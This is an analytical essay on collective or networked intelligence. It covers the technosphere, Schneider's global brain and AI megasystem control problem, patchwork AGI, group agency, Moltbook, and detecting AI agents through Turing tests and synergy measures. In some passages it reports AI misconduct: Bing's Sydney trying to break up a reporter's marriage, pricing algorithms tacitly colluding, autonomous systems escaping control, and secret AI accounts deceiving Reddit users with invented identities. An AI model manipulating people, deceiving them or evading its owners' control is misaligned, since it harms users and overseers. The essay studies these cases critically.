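Donges, Lucht and colleagues (2017), in *The technosphere in Earth system analysis*, consider Haff's position extreme. They agree with him that existing technology limits what people can do. For example, the owners of a coal-fired power station want to recover what they spent on it, so a rapid change to renewable energy is difficult even when many people want one. But they reject the inference that humanity is weak because each individual is. Individuals influence institutions, and institutions can influence technology, a capacity they call *macro-agency*. It emerges from people acting together, not from an independent will. It is less flexible than a person's agency because past decisions and the institution's own rules restrict it.

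Their examples are the worldwide ban on CFCs, ozone-damaging gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and Germany's withdrawal from nuclear power, completed in 2023. In both cases people deliberately abandoned a large-scale technology. But manufacturers found substitutes for CFCs, so people kept their refrigerators, and Germans went on using electricity from other sources. It would be a much harder test to make the whole technosphere use less energy, since Haff thinks that its survival and human welfare both require energy use to grow. He could reply that the CFC ban only exchanged one part of the system for another. But if he said the same about every successful reform, no evidence could count against his view.

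Donges and colleagues also report a finding that gives Haff some support. World3, the computer model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, simulates population, capital, farming, resources and pollution without any planner who makes choices. It has reproduced the world's use of resources since the early 1970s very well. We would expect this if human intentions made little difference to the totals, but also if people could have changed course and didn't, so the model's success doesn't show which explanation is right.

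Their most fundamental criticism is that Haff leaves out people's ability to think about their situation and act on their conclusions. A theory about society can change the society it describes. For example, a bank can fail because enough depositors believe it will and withdraw their money. Haff's theory could become partly true in the same way, if people who accepted it stopped trying to influence large systems. Mendes similarly argues that the technosphere, unlike the oceans, can learn how it works and change what it does, because it includes people. He concludes that humans created the problem of its sustainability and that only they can solve it. His argument doesn't show that they would succeed.

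Haff has answered one of these objections, the claim by Donges and colleagues that his view was incompatible with the humanitarian goals of sustainable development. He replied that a detached, physical view shows which of those goals are achievable. He is right that a description can be unwelcome and still be true, but his reply does not explain the CFC ban. Haff accepts that the technosphere responds to what people do, and his critics accept that most individuals can do little alone, so the remaining disagreement is over organised groups. Haff's rules of impotence and control refer to "most humans" and "a human", so even if both rules were true of individuals, it would not follow that a government or an international treaty must fail.

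### Schneider's Global Brain Argument

Haff's technosphere existed long before chatbots. Schneider, a philosopher at Florida Atlantic University, is concerned with a system that AI would make possible. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, sets out what she calls the Global Brain Argument, which has four premises:

1. AI keeps improving until at least one *hyperintelligent* system exists.
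2. At least one hyperintelligent system is a global brain. It has an extensive, integrated presence on the internet worldwide, and it includes or cooperates with leading apps and search engines.
3. People become nodes in that system by connecting to it.
4. If the first three premises are true, the connected people become part of a global brain.

She concludes that connected people become part of a global brain.

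Schneider's definition of "hyperintelligent" includes *savant systems*, which greatly exceed people in some ways and fall short in others. For example, a language model can write a ten-page paper in seconds but make up some of the facts in it. She counts existing chatbots as savants, so the premise about hyperintelligence is already true by her definition.

It doesn't need brain implants either, although she discusses them at length. A camera that films a beach sends information to a network and receives nothing back. But when someone scrolls through a social network, the system uses their clicks to choose what to show them next, which affects what they click on after that. Schneider calls such a person a *dynamical node*, or d-node, because the influence runs both ways. Since a phone is enough to make someone a d-node, she considers the premise about nodes true as well.

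Schneider's nodes must supply information to the system or carry out some of its processing, as well as influence it and be influenced by it. Two-way influence alone would be a poor test of being part of something, because a shopkeeper and a regular customer may influence each other for years without becoming a single system. A social network's users meet the further requirement because their clicks help determine its recommendations. Nodes can reasonably be called parts of the network in this limited sense, which doesn't imply that anyone's mind has merged with it. Schneider treats that as a separate question, and doubts that simply using a laptop extends a person's mind into it.

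The remaining premise is that a hyperintelligent system is a global brain. Schneider says that she has not fully defended it and that it is hard to know whether it is true, because such a system could have hidden capacities. Barring unforeseen circumstances, she expects it to be true within five to ten years. She completed the paper in January 2025, so that means by some time between 2030 and 2035.

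She requires a global brain to be a *complex adaptive system*, one whose parts keep adjusting to one another and to their surroundings, as the members of an economy do. It may be "leashed in" (controlled by an organisation) or autonomous (able to set goals and act on them by itself). An autonomous global brain could escape everyone's control, while a leashed one would escape its users' control but not its owner's. In either case, the claim in the *Global Brain FAQ* that the users are in charge would be wrong.

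### Systems that nobody owns

An AI megasystem can belong to one company. Schneider's example is Alphabet, whose search engine, email, maps and translation service share information and increasingly rely on the same AI. A *hybrid* megasystem could form from the services of several companies that both compete and cooperate. The *AI Megasystem Control Problem* is how to control such systems. Different organisations design the parts, perhaps with conflicting aims, and some users try to subvert them. The parts may also interact in ways that nobody would expect from studying each one separately.

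In February 2023 an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on an alter ego called Sydney and tried to break up a reporter's marriage. Microsoft could change the chatbot because it ran the service, but no company or government has the same authority over a hybrid megasystem. Schneider compares testing one chatbot at a time to studying a single bird to explain how a flock moves.

She adds that parts often lose options when they form a larger whole, a loss she calls *dissolvence*. A cell in a body can do less than a cell that lives alone, while the body can do much more than either. If people became parts in the same way, Ashby's law implies that they would find the whole harder to control, because it would gain behaviours while they lost responses. However, people who use the same few services do not obviously have fewer options than their grandparents had, and the comparison with cells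 can't show that they will lose any.

Her main experimental example is a game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI ran between two teams of simulated agents. The agents learned to collect objects and use them against the other team, although nobody had shown them how. The experiment shows that competition can produce unplanned strategies, but it is much weaker evidence about a megasystem. OpenAI trained all the agents together in one simulated world, over many millions of rounds, and rewarded them for winning. Rival companies usually train their AI services separately, and nothing rewards those services for forming a team.

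Schneider does not think a global brain would have to be bad. It could be the encyclopaedia that Wells wanted, with proper respect for privacy, and its sensors could give early warning of epidemics and natural disasters. But the same sensors would let a government watch everybody. She worries most about a gradual loss of agency. People already take advice from chatbots and treat some of them as companions, and the companies that run them could use what they know about a person to keep them talking or to change their opinions. People could lose control without anyone taking it by force, because they would go on making choices while the system influenced what they wanted.

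Schneider says she cannot tell whether a global brain already exists. Governments may have secret "shadow megasystems" that combine data from public services with their own sensors, and outsiders cannot know how closely these connect with everything else. She thinks the early stages of a global brain are probably visible now. Secrecy could explain missing evidence, but people could give the same explanation if there were nothing to find.

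### Would separate services join up?

Schneider's case for integration is mainly economic. People want a phone that unlocks the car and knows where they parked it, so companies profit by connecting their products. Governments have similar reasons to combine information from cameras, phones and messages. These incentives make large systems under a single owner likely. Her case is less persuasive for hybrid systems, because the integrated services she describes share databases and follow centrally chosen goals, which rivals normally do not. She also notes that the big technology companies make it inconvenient to combine their services with a competitor's. A company may therefore gain by connecting its own services and keeping everyone else's out. On this evidence, several separate systems, each controlled by its owner, seem more likely than one that nobody owns.

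Common technical standards make it easier to connect companies' systems. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) discusses two, the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents exchange messages and tasks. It predicts that AI agents will form a new layer of the economy, possibly without anyone intending it. But agents can communicate without working towards a common goal, just as employees of rival firms have emailed each other for decades while their firms kept competing. Schneider's premise is quite plausible if "integrated" means that services constantly exchange information and work, but it has much less support if it means that they pursue goals together.

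A looser connection might be enough for people to lose control. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) cite economic research in which competing sellers' pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level by observing the market. The algorithms didn't communicate or have a common plan, but customers paid more, as they would have if the sellers had made a secret agreement. The best-known experiment of this kind used a simulated market with only a few sellers, and the effect could be weaker with many. Still, it shows that separate systems can produce a joint result without anything like a shared mind.

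Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind also describe how a group of agents could become more capable than its members. They define *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as AI that can perform any task people routinely perform. They argue that it might appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, none of them generally intelligent alone, rather than as the single system that most safety research assumes. For example, one agent could divide up the work of producing a financial report. It would ask another to search for market news and company filings, a specialist in reading documents to extract the revenue and profit figures, and an agent that can run code to analyse the trends. It would then combine their results into a report that none of them could have written alone.

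The argument for a patchwork is partly about cost. Using the most powerful model for every small job is wasteful, so businesses will often choose cheaper specialists and systems that send each task to the right one. The argument gets weaker as single models improve, because a model that can do all four jobs doesn't have to be combined with others. Tomašev and colleagues expect specialists to remain slightly cheaper even if powerful models become much cheaper. That could sustain a market in specialists, but it would no longer follow that general intelligence has to appear in the group first.

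They regard integration as a matter of degree that depends on how hard it is to put agents to work. Electricity and computers lowered measured productivity at first, while firms reorganised around them. If agents remain hard to use, the connections between them will stay sparse. If common standards make using them almost effortless, the network could become dense faster than anyone can build safeguards. The change could also be sudden, because a better system for assigning tasks might make existing agents much more capable as a group. This account is more useful than Schneider's premise because it identifies conditions that would speed up or slow integration.

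Schneider's d-nodes are mostly users whose behaviour a system learns from and influences, but in a patchwork, people could be hired specialists who do the physical work or supply a missing skill while the agents set the objectives. That would reverse Heylighen's picture of AI, in which the user supplies the main goal and the machine only works out the steps. The financial report example doesn't go that far, because someone presumably asked for the report and could cancel it. Tomašev and colleagues explain in much more detail how agents could combine their abilities than how a group of agents would come to choose its own objectives.

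They are also more hopeful about control than Schneider. The reasoning inside a single powerful model is hard to inspect, but people can record and restrict the messages and payments that pass between agents. A patchwork might therefore be easier to govern than one AGI. This advantage depends on someone first building an agent marketplace with such controls. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes the default outcome, in which agents take part in the existing human economy. Their dealings would mix with everyone else's across thousands of companies, and no one would have a complete record to inspect.

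## The view that no such intelligence exists

Sceptics think that none of the worldwide networks people have compared to a mind wants anything itself. They see no agents in these networks other than the people, organisations and machines that make them up. Similarly, a group of AI agents could produce financial reports without the group itself wanting anything.

### What makes a group an agent

Some groups do behave like agents, so a sceptic needs a way to tell them from the rest. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed one in their book *Group Agency* (2011). List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, states three conditions. An agent has:

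- *representations*, which encode its beliefs about how things are
- *goals*, which encode how it would like things to be
- an ability to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals and in line with those beliefs.

A person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it meets all three conditions. A robot or a company could too, since none of the three requires a brain or feelings.

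We can't observe a company's beliefs directly, so List's test is whether we need to assume them to explain what the company does. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields because they can't explain certain events without them, and he thinks we have the same provisional reason to believe in a group agent when our best explanations require one. He compares this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*, on which a system is an agent if we can usefully predict it by assuming that it has beliefs and goals. That assumption helps us predict people and complex animals, but not volcanoes.

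The pedestrians in a street fail the test, because we learn nothing by treating them as one agent. List also excludes workers on strike. They cooperate for a common purpose, but the individual workers are still the agents. A trade union has a better claim to being an agent, since it can keep the same policy for decades while its members and officers change.

### A firm, a market and the internet

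A firm represents its situation in accounts and forecasts, sets out its goals as targets, and acts by hiring people and signing contracts. List says that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's model of a self-interested, rational agent better than any human does.

One could object that the firm's goals are only shorthand for those of its managers. List and Pettit answer that a group's view can differ from the view of most of its members. Suppose three directors must decide whether to build a factory, and the firm's policy is to build if and only if demand is growing and the site is safe.

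| | Is demand growing? | Is the site safe? | Should the firm build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | yes | yes | yes |
| Director B | yes | no | no |
| Director C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each director is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. If the firm votes on the two conditions and then applies its policy, it will build a factory that two of its three directors oppose. An outsider would predict this better from the firm's commitments than from what most directors want.

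However, an outsider who knew every vote and the voting procedure could predict the firm's decision without mentioning its beliefs. Some philosophers therefore doubt that even firms are agents. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's account with the anthropologist Michael Tomasello's work on how individuals evolved to coordinate their intentions. If coordination between individuals can explain everything a firm does, List's test gives us no reason to count the firm as an additional agent.

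A market has something like representations. When a tin mine floods, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers who have never heard of the mine use less. A goal is harder to find. Heylighen wrote that a market's goal is to satisfy demand, but buyers want tin and sellers want money, and those wishes are enough to explain the new price. A firm that loses its main supplier looks for another. If a government bans a trade, some traders may look for a way around the ban, but the market does nothing beyond what they do.

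The internet has some features of an agent but lacks others. Its routers keep tables of which paths are open, and when an anchor cuts an undersea cable, they send the traffic another way. They therefore have a representation, the simple goal of delivering traffic, and an action that fits both. But engineers gave the routers this goal, and each network's operator sets its own rules about whose traffic to carry. The internet also stores millions of pages that contradict one another, and nothing makes it settle on one view, as the directors had to. It is hard to name an online event that we could explain only by assuming the internet wanted it. To qualify as an agent, a worldwide network would have to keep a reasonably consistent picture of its situation and pursue the same end by new means when someone blocked the old ones.

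This argument does not rule out two kinds of large networked intelligence. The first is the state. List counts whole states as agents, and the largest have more than a billion members. Their governments, budgets and official positions make them easy to recognise as agents. The second is a network that has no goals but still solves problems as a whole, as a market does when it allocates scarce tin among thousands of factories. The sceptics' case is therefore strong against a single worldwide agent but much weaker against collective problem-solving.

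### Who does the work and who owns the network

In *Digital Maoism*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2006) objected on moral grounds to talk of a "hive mind". He thought that people who believed the internet was an entity with something to say would undervalue the people who had said it. He did not try to prove that no such mind could exist.

Lanier's example was popurls, a website that collected the most popular items from other websites, whose users had chosen them by vote. On 27 May 2006 the main news organisations led with a serious earthquake in Java, but popurls gave it at best the same prominence as a student's record for eating ice cream. Lanier complained that an algorithm ran such a page and no person took responsibility for it. He also thought people lower their standards to make a supposed new intelligence look clever, as they did with the talking paper clip in Microsoft's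 software.

He also pointed out that Google News had better funding and a more secure future than most of the reporters whose stories it displayed, writing, "The aggregator is richer than the aggregated." Calling the result the mind of the web leaves out both the reporters and the company. On this view, we should ask who does the work, who gets paid and who can change the rules. The same questions apply to language models, which companies train on the writing of millions of people and sell as a service.

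Lanier accepted that groups can be very clever. When students guess the number of jellybeans in a jar, for example, their average is usually close. But he thought a group was likely to be smart only if it didn't define its own questions, if its answer could be judged by a simple result, and if individuals controlled the quality of its information. A global brain that chose its own goals would fail the first condition.

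The writers who replied to Lanier disagreed about how much individuals mattered. Jimmy Wales, who co-founded Wikipedia, said he had no special faith in collectives, because individuals using their own judgement wrote the encyclopaedia. Kevin Kelly, the first executive editor of *Wired*, thought the hive mind kept surprising people with how much it could do, but would always need some design and control from above. The historian George Dyson was not reassured by the stupidity of online crowds, because a real artificial intelligence would be unfathomable to people and might look just as stupid. Dyson is right that a silly web page can't rule out a hidden mind, but being compatible with such a mind doesn't make the page evidence for it.

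Lanier's argument has a similar limit, because a belief can have bad effects and still be true. Calling a group an agent also doesn't always hide the people in it. List uses group agency to argue that a company can be responsible for what it does, which can help the victims of an oil spill if no single employee did enough to be blamed.

### A single AI or state might come first

Even if a diffuse intelligence could form, a more concentrated one might take power first. Heylighen's "Return to Eden?" appeared in a book co-edited by Ben Goertzel, who researches artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Dialogue 11.1* (2015), a reply in the same book that is apparently by Goertzel, accepts that a benevolent global brain is plausible. But it finds no strong argument that this is particularly likely, compared with disasters in which individual AGI systems become superintelligent and dominant first.

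Bostrom calls the extreme case a *singleton*, a world order in which one decision-making agency at the top has effective control and can prevent any threat to its supremacy. It could be a dominant AI or a world government, whether democratic or tyrannical. Under a dictatorship, billions of people might still use the internet, but the dictator would decide the large questions. Bostrom's definition also covers a strong set of global norms with effective enforcement, however. A singleton of that sort might have no ruler, and would be very close to Heylighen's global community that makes its own laws. The objection therefore works against a global brain only if the singleton is a single machine or a small group of people.

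How likely that is depends partly on how quickly AI improves. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, expects the world to be transformed much less than 16 years after the first human-level AI. If one laboratory's system improved that quickly while others lagged behind, a global network would have little time to develop. If many organisations reached the same level together, no single system would have to dominate. Goertzel also criticises pessimists for treating the worst outcomes as likely when they have shown only that such outcomes are possible, much as the reply to Heylighen criticises his optimism.

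Elsewhere Goertzel predicts that early AGI systems will join with people and more specialised AI programs to form a global brain, and that this network, rather than any individual machine, will become superintelligent. That is close to Heylighen's position. In any case, an argument about which intelligence will come first can't rule out that a networked intelligence already exists.

### Is the United States conscious?

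The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel challenges the intuition that a mind can't be spread across many people. Materialists hold that people are conscious only because of how the matter in them is organised. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2014), Schwitzgebel argues that materialists should probably accept that the United States has its own stream of experience, in addition to those of its citizens.

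He begins with two imaginary species. The supersquids of Sirius have brains distributed across a thousand tentacles, which can detach and travel across the sea while staying in contact by light signals. The antheads of Antares look like woolly mammoths, but ten million insects do the work of neurons in their heads and humps. Both species talk, make friends and appreciate art. A materialist who denied them consciousness because of their odd construction would be prejudiced, and accepting that they are conscious means accepting that a mind can have gaps between its parts and that its parts can be animals. Since most materialists believe that rabbits are conscious, they also can't require a group to be very clever before they count it as conscious.

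Schwitzgebel then compares the United States with a brain. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each. The country has about 3 × 10⁸ people, each with about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells in an eye. He supposes that 1 part in 300 of what those cells receive counts as communication from other people. The totals are then equal:

- brain: 10¹¹ × 10³ = 10¹⁴ connections
- United States: 3 × 10⁸ × 10⁸ ÷ 300 = 10¹⁴ connections.

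The match depends on choosing 1 in 300, and many of those cells receive the same television picture. But Schwitzgebel doesn't think quantity is enough, because a huge download wouldn't be conscious, and he puts more weight on organisation. The United States monitors itself through a census, states its position through diplomats and, he thinks, responds to threats at least as intelligently as a small mammal does.

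Other philosophers sent Schwitzgebel objections. Fred Dretske suggested that the United States' representations depend on the minds of other conscious beings, as a thermometer's reading depends on its users. Schwitzgebel answers that citizens are parts of the country, not outside users, so the comparison may not hold. David Chalmers raised a more troublesome possibility, without endorsing it. If a mammoth were controlled by two intelligent beings who sat in its hump and talked, nearly all of its intelligence would come from them and very little from the connection between them, so we might reasonably deny that the mammoth had a mind of its own. The United States might be like this, since its cleverness comes largely from its citizens.

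Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, looks for another way for materialists to avoid concluding that the United States is probably conscious. In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel replies that Kammerer's principle seems designed just to avoid this conclusion and might still count some real groups as conscious. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *New Paper in Draft*, leaves open whether readers should accept the conclusion, give up materialism, find a reason to treat countries differently, or distrust this kind of metaphysics. He also says that humanity as a whole may do less as a unit than the United States does. Someone could therefore accept a conscious United States and still reject a global brain.

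List thinks that states are agents but probably not conscious. In *What is it Like to be a Group Agent?* (2016), he tentatively argues from *integrated information theory*, which ties consciousness to how much information a system integrates as a whole. In one version of the theory, if one system lies inside another, only the one that integrates more information is conscious. A brain presumably integrates more than a company, so the employees would be conscious and the company would not. Schwitzgebel objects that a large and complicated enough election could then make every voter unconscious, and that the change could depend on a single postal vote.

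We can decide whether a network is an agent, which matters for predicting what it will do, without settling whether it is conscious. A company with no feelings can still close a town's only factory because it expects higher profits elsewhere. A network might also have some dim experience but pursue no goal, in which case it would have no plan for people to detect or resist. The dispute about consciousness still matters for deciding whether the network's own welfare counts.

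### Moltbook

In late January 2026 Matt Schlicht, the head of Octane AI, opened Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. It works like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and separate communities, and its slogan is "A Social Network for AI Agents. Humans welcome to observe." *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) cites the site's own totals of more than 2.8 million agents and 12 million comments. Moltbook was therefore a good place to check whether separate AI agents tend to form a larger mind.

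The science magazine Nautilus described AI agents that founded a religion called Crustafarianism, discussed consciousness and plotted to overthrow humanity. A few people concluded that the singularity, the point at which technology outruns human understanding, had arrived. Others suspected that AI companies had staged the behaviour to make their chatbots look intelligent.

It soon turned out that people were impersonating some of the agents on Moltbook and telling others what to post. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as a society with no human users in the interaction, which is hard to reconcile with this. On 1 February, a leak exposed private messages and users' email addresses. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz that millions of API keys, the credentials programs use to log in, were exposed. Wiz called Moltbook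 "The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control". A strange post is therefore poor evidence of what agents do when people leave them alone.

Human interests also appear in the structure of the network. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) ranks accounts by how often they fall on the shortest path between other accounts. The top account belongs to a magazine about fashion, music and art, and the second promotes a service for connecting agents. Others near the top offer to launch cryptocurrency tokens or pass on tips. These agents may have written their own posts, but people probably gave many of them something to advertise. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) asks whether the network's structure came from the agents' own interactions or from central promotion and outside coordination, which statistical tests can help to answer.

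The agents did influence one another to some extent. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 of them over the first month. They responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of their communities and enforced them in other communities too. But they often strayed from their declared personalities and seldom engaged with one another's arguments or feelings. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) also found little sustained exchange, although short chains of contacts connected the whole network, as in human networks. It concludes that Moltbook was either a thin imitation of human social media or a form of social life very unlike the human one.

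The shared norms are the best evidence here of something more than a collection of separate agents. But the agents run on language models that learned from similar text, so they might behave alike without coordinating. Even norms they developed together would not make them one agent, just as villagers who cooperate to maintain a well remain separate people on List's account. These findings do not show that Moltbook as a whole had a goal or acted to achieve one.

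Schneider agreed that the bots were not conscious. She told Nautilus she was not surprised the bots had produced a religion, since the models had learned from human behaviour and science fiction, and that many of the posts were just people having fun. But she saw Moltbook as a "tinker-toy case" of a global brain. Her concern about the unforeseen effects of interacting agents applies whether or not they form a single mind. Unlike a hybrid megasystem, Moltbook was a closed platform that its owner could shut off.

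Moltbook's ownership supports Lanier's view of such networks. Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought the site from another company in March 2026, according to a Reuters report that *Form Without Function* cites. The sale took place while commentators were debating whether the site's agents were becoming a new kind of being.

Moltbook is much weaker evidence about what AI agents could do as a group. The studies cover a few weeks on one discussion site, where nobody had given the agents a common task or rewarded them for succeeding together. Agents with a shared objective and tools to act outside a forum would be a harder test of the sceptics' view.

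## Could one person detect it?

Anyone could read Moltbook, yet researchers needed statistics on thousands of accounts to judge whether its agents were doing anything together. An ordinary member of a much larger network has far less to go on. How far that member could get depends on what there is to notice, because "detecting the network" can mean three different tasks:

- *Noticing influence* means finding that the network changes what you do or believe. It takes a comparison between how you behave with the network and how you would behave without it.
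- *Noticing a machine* means finding that a correspondent is a program. The evidence may lie in the conversation, or in records of how the account behaves.
- *Noticing an agent* means finding that many members act as one. It takes evidence about many members at once, including how they respond when circumstances change.

Only the last is detection in the strict sense, and it is easy to mistake the others for it.

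### Influence

One person can sometimes test for influence at home. Suppose a woman tosses a coin every morning for two months, opens her news app only on heads, and writes down each night how much she spent and how she felt. If her spending or mood differs clearly between heads days and tails days, the app is probably affecting her. She needs the coin because otherwise a bad day might both lead her to open the app and worsen her mood, and the app would wrongly seem to be the cause.

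Her experiment would miss slow changes. If several years of the app have made her more suspicious of her neighbours, she will be about as suspicious on tails as on heads. Schneider, who worries most about such gradual influence, compares people who come to rely on chatbots to the frog in the fable that doesn't notice its water heating up. An old diary might reveal such a change, but it wouldn't show what caused it.

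### Machines that pass as people

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in 1950 in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran 1,023 rounds of this test with students and online participants. Each judge talked to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes and then picked the one they thought was human. A judge who guessed at random would mistake the machine for the human half the time.

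| System | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa 3.1 with a persona | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1 without one | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

The persona was an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Using this persona, GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, convinced judges that it was human more often than the real people did. ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s, also convinced judges in almost a quarter of its games, so some judges were easy to fool.

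Judges who knew about language models or often used chatbots did not consistently do better. Judges made small talk in 61% of games, and questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. They did best when they said something bizarre or typed a command people use to make a chatbot ignore its instructions. Few people would try either on a stranger who might be human.

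Later tests gave mixed results. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Finnish version, whose designers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times, which is no better than guessing, though the sample is small. People did better in the group chats of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), where 72% of their judgements were correct. The AI systems there wrote messages more than three times as long as people's, which may have given some of them away, but participants still mistook too many of them for humans. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports 73% accuracy for human judges of spoken dialogue. Nine AI models given the same task did worse, averaging 45%, with the best at 63%.

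All these judges knew machines were present and were looking for them, but readers of r/changemyview had no such warning. On this Reddit forum, which had 3.8 million users in 2025, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there for about four months. According to The Decoder, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", which posters award to a comment that has changed or seriously challenged their view. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists some of the bots' invented identities, including a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor.

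Dataconomy (2025) reports that nobody in the forum flagged the accounts during the experiment. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025), in the Washington Post, reports that the moderators learned of it because the researchers told them. Some readers may have had doubts that they kept to themselves. The people who awarded deltas noticed the influence and said so publicly, but apparently credited it to a human. They also couldn't tell from a single thread that accounts in many other threads belonged to the same team.

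Reddit's own systems did somewhat better. According to Administrata, a site that reposted the 404 Media story, there were 34 accounts, and automated spam filters eventually hid the posts of 21 of them. Spam filters can react to an account's behaviour without assessing whether its arguments sound human, so this doesn't mean Reddit had recognised the machines or the experiment.

The main ethical objection was that the people in the forum had not agreed to take part. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", Live Science reports. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but warned the principal investigator. The university later said that the researchers would not publish the results and that its ethics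 committee would review such work more strictly. The researchers argued that the benefits of understanding AI persuasion outweighed the harm.

Asking people for consent is difficult in this kind of study because it tells them what to look for. But the moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using an offline archive of the same forum, without deceiving anyone. That method can measure how persuasive a comment is, but not whether unsuspecting readers would notice a machine. Even so, answering that question did not require anyone to pose as a survivor of sexual assault.

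### Two random bits

Recognising that many members act as one is harder, regardless of how skilled they are at disguise. Suppose two members of a network, A and B, each toss a coin and write 1 for heads or 0 for tails. The network's result is 1 if their numbers differ and 0 if they match.

| A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who watches only A learns nothing about the result. When A writes 0, the result is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and the same is true when A writes 1. Watching only B is equally useless. Someone who watches both knows the result every time. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely:

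- information from A alone = 0 bits
- information from B alone = 0 bits
- information from A and B together = 1 bit.

*Synergy* is information that the parts carry only together. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, distinguish it from two other kinds. Information is *unique* if only one part carries it, and *redundant* if several parts each carry it, as when two people read the same thermometer. The total is then

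information from both = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergy.

The information available from A alone is the redundant part plus the part unique to A. In the coin example this sum is 0, so if neither part can be negative, both are 0. The same reasoning applies to B, which leaves 1 = 0 + 0 + 0 + 1, so all the information is synergy. In most cases, the three equations are not enough to determine the four quantities, so researchers must first choose a definition of redundancy, and they have not agreed on one.

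A larger network can make the problem worse. Suppose a million members each toss a coin and write 1 for heads or 0 for tails, and the result is 1 if an odd number of them write 1. Someone who watches 999,999 of them still knows nothing about the result, because the last coin can reverse it. Even if a member could see the result of each round, after thousands of rounds their own numbers would look unrelated to the results, and they would have no hint that they had contributed.

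This is the worst case. A shopper's purchases are slightly correlated with a supermarket's total sales, and enough data would reveal the correlation. The worst case proves only that a member can take part in a joint result and find no trace of it in their own experience. Synergy is also far from enough for agency. A landing light with a switch at each end of the stairs can work in the same way, coming on when the switches are in different positions, but it has no goals.

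### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looked for synergy in groups of ten AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and didn't know the size of the group. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

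Agents that all behave alike have trouble with this task. Suppose ten agents need their numbers to add up to 63. If they all say 6, the total is 60, and if they all say 7, it is 70, so they can swing between too low and too high forever. They reach 63 if seven of them say 6 and three say 7, but nobody has told them which agents should say which number.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the agents received only the rules. In the persona condition, each agent also received a character with a name, occupation, personality and values. In the third condition, the agents had personas and were told to "think about what other agents might do".

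One of his measures asks how well the group's present error (the gap between its total and the target) predicts its next error, and subtracts what each agent's present guess predicts alone:

score = I(group now; group next) − sum of I(each agent now; group next),

where *I* stands for the information that one thing gives about another. A positive score means that the total carries information about the group's future that the agents, taken singly, do not. The score can miss synergy, because if several agents carry the same information, the formula subtracts it several times. Riedl compared the scores with those of shuffled copies of the data. He also measured synergy directly in pairs of agents.

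Both measures indicated synergy in all three conditions, but agents with personas took on more distinct roles, and the instruction to think about others strengthened this effect. The guesses of three agents, taken together, reliably carried information about the group's next error only with that instruction, and even then the best pair was about as informative as all three. The conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups found the number. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups did better when they had both. A good team plausibly needs a common aim as well as different roles.

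Riedl's weakest result is the most important one for detection. When he tested groups one at a time with the first measure, about 3.5% passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, compared with the 5% or so expected by chance. The pooled evidence was very strong (p < 10⁻¹⁶), presumably because many groups leaned slightly in the same direction. Even a complete record of a single group would therefore rarely have given someone good evidence of synergy from this test. Riedl had good evidence because he could run hundreds of groups, but there is only one internet to test. A long record of one network could partly make up for this, provided that its members' habits didn't change too much.

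Three other large models gave similar results, while a small one, Llama 8B, mostly failed to coordinate. Riedl used only one task, and his direct measure of synergy covers only pairs, so it would miss synergy that arises only among three or more agents. He did not test whether the groups outperformed a single agent, and he warns against inferring sophisticated cognition or consciousness from synergy. Riedl and Rosas (2026) reuse the same findings to illustrate their method, so their paper is not an independent replication.

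### Members who don't know they are members

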